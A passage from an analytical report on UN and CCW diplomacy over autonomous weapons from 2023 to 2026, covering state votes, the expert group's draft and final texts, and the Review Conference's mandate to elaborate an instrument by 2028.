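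Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. Its delegate mentioned presentations in Geneva on their value in defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines, but gave no error rates. If the claim is right, it is a reason not to ban all autonomous weapons. But the appeal would leave many of them legal, so Russia would need to show that the types facing a ban were more accurate than people, which it did not try to do.

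Egypt's delegate said that even if an algorithm could work out what was legal, it could never determine what was ethical, and should therefore never fully control a decision to kill or harm people. This objection would stand even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The UN press office put the point about control in the headline of its summary, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Russia, by contrast, had complained that the draft placed too much weight on ethics and human rights, and denied that these could be the only basis for banning a type of weapon.

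### Is it too early for a treaty?

The United States voted yes but said the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a binding instrument. It preferred a set of draft articles it had submitted in Geneva in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles would spell out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and what armies should do to follow it. The American delegate said this work should be finished before anyone could responsibly negotiate a treaty. She supported the resolution because the Secretary-General's report could help the Geneva group, and she opposed any process parallel to that group's.

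Australia took almost the same position, and Japan also promoted the draft articles. All three governments could vote for L.56 because it committed them only to a report and another debate.

China abstained, although its stated position was more open to a treaty than that of the United States. Its delegate said that China would support negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states had agreed on matters such as the characteristics of these weapons. That condition is hard to meet in a forum that works by consensus, because any government that wants to delay a treaty, China included, can withhold agreement on the definition.

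The delegate from Brazil, which had chaired the Geneva group in 2022 and 2023, said governments were split over timing because some feared that technology would outpace diplomacy, while others hoped to develop the weapons and wanted to understand their potential before accepting limits. A reasonable argument for waiting is that good rules are difficult to write for weapons that nobody has defined. But by the time the weapons' military value is clear, armed forces may already rely on them, and the appeal was meant to get rules in place before that happened.

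### Geneva or New York?

Most of the states that explained a no vote or an abstention objected to the Assembly taking up the subject at all. Russia accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the expert group and move the discussion to the United Nations in New York. India said parallel mandates would duplicate effort, and China and Israel also wanted to keep the subject in Geneva. Türkiye acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the text to emphasise the CCW, but still saw a risk of a competing process.

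The Geneva talks benefit from including military and technical experts, as well as the states developing the weapons, whose cooperation a treaty would need to have much effect. Yet Russia also praised the consensus rule, which lets it block any text it dislikes. Many smaller countries, including Haiti, Kiribati, Equatorial Guinea and Vanuatu, are not members of the CCW. Those four all spoke about autonomous weapons in New York that October. Indonesia voted yes partly because the resolution would bring non-members into the discussion.

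Some states that supported a treaty wanted to negotiate it within the CCW. Pakistan called for a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, and Argentina recalled that it had already proposed a protocol with other countries. On 23 October, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023), the European Union backed the two-part approach but called the CCW "the relevant forum" and said it expected results there. Egypt blamed the lack of progress in Geneva on states that believed they could keep their technological lead, and it wanted the United Nations to do more of the work.

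States also disagreed about the word "lethal", which is in the resolution's title, though much of the text refers only to "autonomous weapons systems". China said that these were two different concepts, and Israel warned that dropping lethality would broaden and slow the debate. India also wanted to keep the emphasis on "lethal". The same complaint could apply to the appeal, whose definition does not depend on whether a weapon is meant to kill. A treaty limited to lethal weapons might leave out systems designed to disable people or destroy equipment.

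Iran, which abstained, also found the terminology unclear. It thought human rights did not belong in a disarmament text and objected to the mention of a conference that had excluded some states.

### The campaigners' response

Stop Killer Robots welcomed the appeal the day it was made and told states that they could take a step towards fulfilling it by voting for the coming resolution. After the committee vote, Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) called the result a step forward but said that the resolution "does not go far enough to call for negotiations". The campaign had known this before the vote but supported the draft because it hoped that broad agreement on a modest text would make it easier to start negotiations later.

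Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition, responded similarly in January 2024. It urged countries that had voted yes to promote negotiations, and noted that the Assembly could consider issues the Geneva talks had neglected, such as human rights and the risk of an arms race. Mary Wareham, its arms advocacy director, said the resolution's wide support showed that governments were "prepared to take action".

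Wareham's conclusion is too optimistic if "action" means a treaty. Before the vote, Stop Killer Robots had counted 100 states in favour of negotiating new law, so at least 64 of the 164 yes votes came from states outside that count. Some of them may have been undecided, but the United States and Australia had said that they did not want to negotiate yet. The vote is better evidence that governments were willing to keep discussing autonomous weapons, and that most did not object to doing so in New York.

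Stop Killer Robots analysed the 58 submissions that states and groups of states made for the Secretary-General's 2024 report and found that 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those still opposed to a treaty or undecided. The governments that chose to respond may not be typical of the whole UN membership, and support for some form of regulation does not necessarily mean support for a treaty.

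### Later votes

The Assembly returned to the subject in 2024 and 2025. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes that the 2024 resolution provided for informal consultations in 2025 but still did not mandate treaty negotiations. The 2025 text came closer to the appeal by mentioning future negotiations, but it did not start them and left the work in Geneva.

| Year | Result (for, against, abstaining) | Main request | US vote |
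|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152–4–11 in the Assembly | A report on the views of states and others | Yes |
| 2024 | 166–3–15 in the Assembly | Informal consultations in 2025 | Yes |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 in the First Committee | Completion of the elements of an instrument in Geneva, with a view to future negotiations | No |

The United States changed its vote in 2025, after a change of administration, and joined Russia in opposing the resolution. Most other governments continued to support the annual resolutions.

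## The Geneva talks and the 2026 deadline

While the General Assembly voted each autumn, diplomats in Geneva worked on the rules. According to the UN's *Final report* (2025), CCW members met there from 15 to 17 November 2023, six weeks after the appeal, and extended the expert group's work. The group had until the 2026 Review Conference to set out what an agreement on autonomous weapons might contain.

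### Elements of an instrument

According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element could be a definition, a ban or a duty to test weapons. The instrument could be a treaty protocol or a declaration with no legal force. Supporters of a treaty could therefore draft rules for one, and opponents could take part without accepting that there should be one. Even if the group completed its task, the members would have to decide separately, by consensus, to start negotiating a treaty.

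Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, held thirty days of formal meetings over the three years. From the second session of 2024, delegations worked on his "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks progressed.

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal" in the group's name, the definition included weapons used only to injure people or damage objects. Under this text, states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure they could deactivate the weapon in time or that it would disable itself. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, for example through machine learning during use. This restriction was much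 narrower than the appeal's sentence on machine learning, since a classifier that had stopped learning before deployment would satisfy it.

### The draft of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, In den Bosch circulated a draft of the group's final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, listed what states should keep in the draft and what they should add.

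| The 2023 appeal | Draft of July 2026 | The ICRC's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects | No use of weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires; requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Keep |
| Keep human control over life-and-death decisions | Human judgement and control, with four practical measures | Keep, with the same level of detail |
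| Prohibit machines that take lives without human involvement | No ban on weapons that target people | Add a ban |
| Limit targets, place, duration and force | Practical measures for human control, but no limit to military objectives by nature | Restore the limit |
| Conclude a treaty by 2026 | Legal force left open | Negotiate a treaty in 2027 |

The ICRC repeated its argument for a ban, that weapons aimed at people would be likely to strike the wounded and those surrendering. It also warned that police and other security forces might adopt the weapons. Human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and a machine that fires at anyone matching a profile could hardly meet that standard. The ICRC added that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify the weapons. It proposed banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons",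 along with any whose target profile represents people.

The ICRC said earlier versions had included the limit to military objectives by nature, although the December text used the looser phrase "military objects". The ICRC wanted the limit restored because other objects can stop being military targets before the weapon strikes, as a civilian bus does once the soldiers it carried have left.

The ICRC warned that without these two additions, the text would risk merely restating existing law. It still called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. This was a sensible tactic, since negotiators need a mandate first and can add a ban later. It also meant the ICRC endorsed a starting point that lacked the rule most important to its moral argument.

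### The renewed appeal

On 25 August 2026, six days before the expert group's last session, Guterres and Spoljaric issued a second joint appeal. As in the first, they asked for a binding instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, and pointed out that people who develop the technology had raised the alarm. In 2023 they had written of a moral line, and they now warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing" a "moral red line". They also argued that the gap between the technology and the rules had widened since their first appeal.

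In 2023 the UN and the Red Cross left the choice of forum open. This time they called the November Review Conference the "clearest path available" to negotiations and the expert group's work the "ideal basis" for them.

They wrote that negotiations "must begin now" and that states should adopt a treaty urgently, but they did not set a new date for concluding one. Repeating the 2026 target would have been unrealistic with four months of the year left and no negotiations under way. Without a date, however, governments could agree that a treaty was urgent and still delay.

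### Were autonomous weapons already in use?

At the press briefing on the renewed appeal, the ICRC's Laurent Gisel said that weapons which select and engage targets without further human intervention "already exist". The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) likewise calls them "already a reality". Ships' defensive guns and radar-hunting munitions had met the definition for years.

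The newer claim was that drones were choosing their own targets in combat. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls* attributed this to "unconfirmed reports". In November, activists said armed forces had used such drones in a few instances but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, mentioned alarm about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East but did not describe a particular attack.

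Outsiders will struggle to settle the question because an operator may steer a drone on one flight and let its software choose the target on the next. Campaigners sometimes blur the question further. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, spoke of autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, "including AI in the targeting cycle", which can also describe software that only recommends targets to people.

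### The last week of the expert group

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. By the Thursday, In den Bosch had revised the draft again, and he explained the changes in a session transcribed in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had dropped a paragraph that, in the December version, told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

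Switzerland called the revised text the minimum needed to move forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil also said it could not accept more dilution. Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

More deletions followed. On the Friday, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian resistance put agreement in doubt. That evening In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past midnight and still formally end on its last day. Delegations adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday.

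The final report kept a definition, the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch said that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law.

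These cuts removed much of what linked the text to the appeal. Guterres and Spoljaric had objected to autonomous weapons on ethical grounds and had used unpredictability as their main criterion for a ban. The narrower legal scope also weakens protection against the police use that worried the ICRC, because humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. France's delegate later said the text still lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters.

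The definition survived, but it has a gap. Before the group adopted it, In den Bosch said for the record that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone sent to find and attack any tank in a valley would therefore count as autonomous. But he distinguished this from an attack on a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers had identified themselves. A drone that chooses its targets within such a formation would apparently fall outside the definition, an exception the appeal does not contain.

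Delegations also disagreed about the purpose of the text they had agreed on. In the UN transcript of the final day, Türkiye's delegate accepted the text but insisted that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

The weak result may be partly due to which countries spoke most. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, logged the speakers at the March session and found that Russia had intervened more often than anyone else. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had declared no position. Supporters had a much smaller lead in this group than in the campaign's overall counts.

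### Proposals for the next mandate

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue, but it did not recommend negotiations. Members discussed the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, which is recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria said it was well below expectations and that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. Panama suggested that five days of meetings a year would be enough if the discussions were only going to continue as before.

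Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States praised the definition and the passages on human judgement, but wanted a mandate of several years to study how existing law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. India also asked for more time to deliberate.

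In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), they wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. In New York on 29 October, 163 countries voted for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons.

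On the eve of the conference, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose any negotiations on binding rules, according to the Reuters report *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two sides therefore disagreed about both the kind of document and how quickly to produce it.

### The Review Conference

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributed the dispute to Russia. Russian objections to the rules of procedure later forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference had only five days and needed everyone's agreement, so the lost time put pressure on the states that wanted a result.

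Talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words. The 128 members agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Conference president Julien Thöni of Switzerland said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The members left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

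The new mandate runs for as long as Schialer proposed but does not include his draft protocol. It goes further than the previous mandate because members must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. But the American delegate had already spoken of "the elaboration of an instrument" in September, while asking for more time, so the phrase committed the United States to little beyond what it had been prepared to discuss.

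The appeal's deadline passed without a treaty or a clear mandate to negotiate one. ABC News described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for starting negotiations, which is a more lenient standard. States would have met that standard only if "elaborating" an instrument whose legal force is undecided counts as negotiating a treaty.

### Reactions

Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and said it showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively, because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

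The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the outcome was disappointing when "the technology is racing ahead", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

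A diplomat from a country in favour of new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse". This is probably the fairest of these verdicts, because any single member could have blocked the new mandate and left the expert group with no work to continue. But Thöni's concrete result was permission to write a text, and campaigners were right that nothing in the mandate obliges the military powers to accept binding limits in 2028.

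### What the counts of supporters measure

In September, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations based on the expert group's text. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the 128. Some of the 76 had not yet said they wanted the result to be legally binding. The states had also endorsed versions of the text from before the final cuts, so the figure does not show how many were content with the report the group adopted.

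Automated Decision Research also counted 130 states that had expressed general support for a binding instrument since its monitoring began. The CCW has 128 members, several of which oppose a treaty, so the 130 must include governments with no say in the Geneva decision. Van Rooijen said in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) that about a dozen states were opposed.

Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published a further count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100 and said these states supported binding rules within a short time. Both figures measure support for binding rules, whatever text the negotiations might start from, so the rise from 76 to 98 is not evidence that 22 governments changed their minds between September and November.

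### Leave the CCW or stay?

After the conference, some observers and former military officials said, with good reason, that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Over the previous three years, a few delegations had removed provisions that most others wanted, and Russia had used procedure to delay a conference whose outcome it could veto anyway. Governments that negotiated elsewhere could include a ban on targeting people in their treaty and give a full role to countries outside the CCW.

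Some supporters of a treaty still want to stay in the Geneva talks. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate at the preparatory meeting, but warned that splitting the work between forums would deepen divisions. South Korea, which has been more cautious about a treaty, stressed that all the major states need to be involved. Their participation has led to some agreement, with the United States accepting a common definition and a text on human judgement, and Russia joining the consensus on both. A new treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the countries most able to build these weapons.

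Panama raised a possible middle course, calling a negotiating conference by majority under Article 8 of the CCW. The 70 members in favour of negotiations would be enough in principle. But 47 countries had declared in the expert group's final week that they were determined to work towards a consensus outcome, so some supporters of negotiations may not be willing to start them over the objections of Russia and the United States.

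The better choice depends on which part of the appeal a government cares about most. A shared reading of existing law is worth little unless the armies with the most advanced weapons agree to it, so governments that mainly want this should find the CCW worth another two years. But a ban on autonomous weapons that target people was absent even from the July draft, before the hardest bargaining began, and Russia rejects any new prohibition. Governments that want this ban soon will probably have to write it without the main military powers and hope that it influences them even if they don't join.
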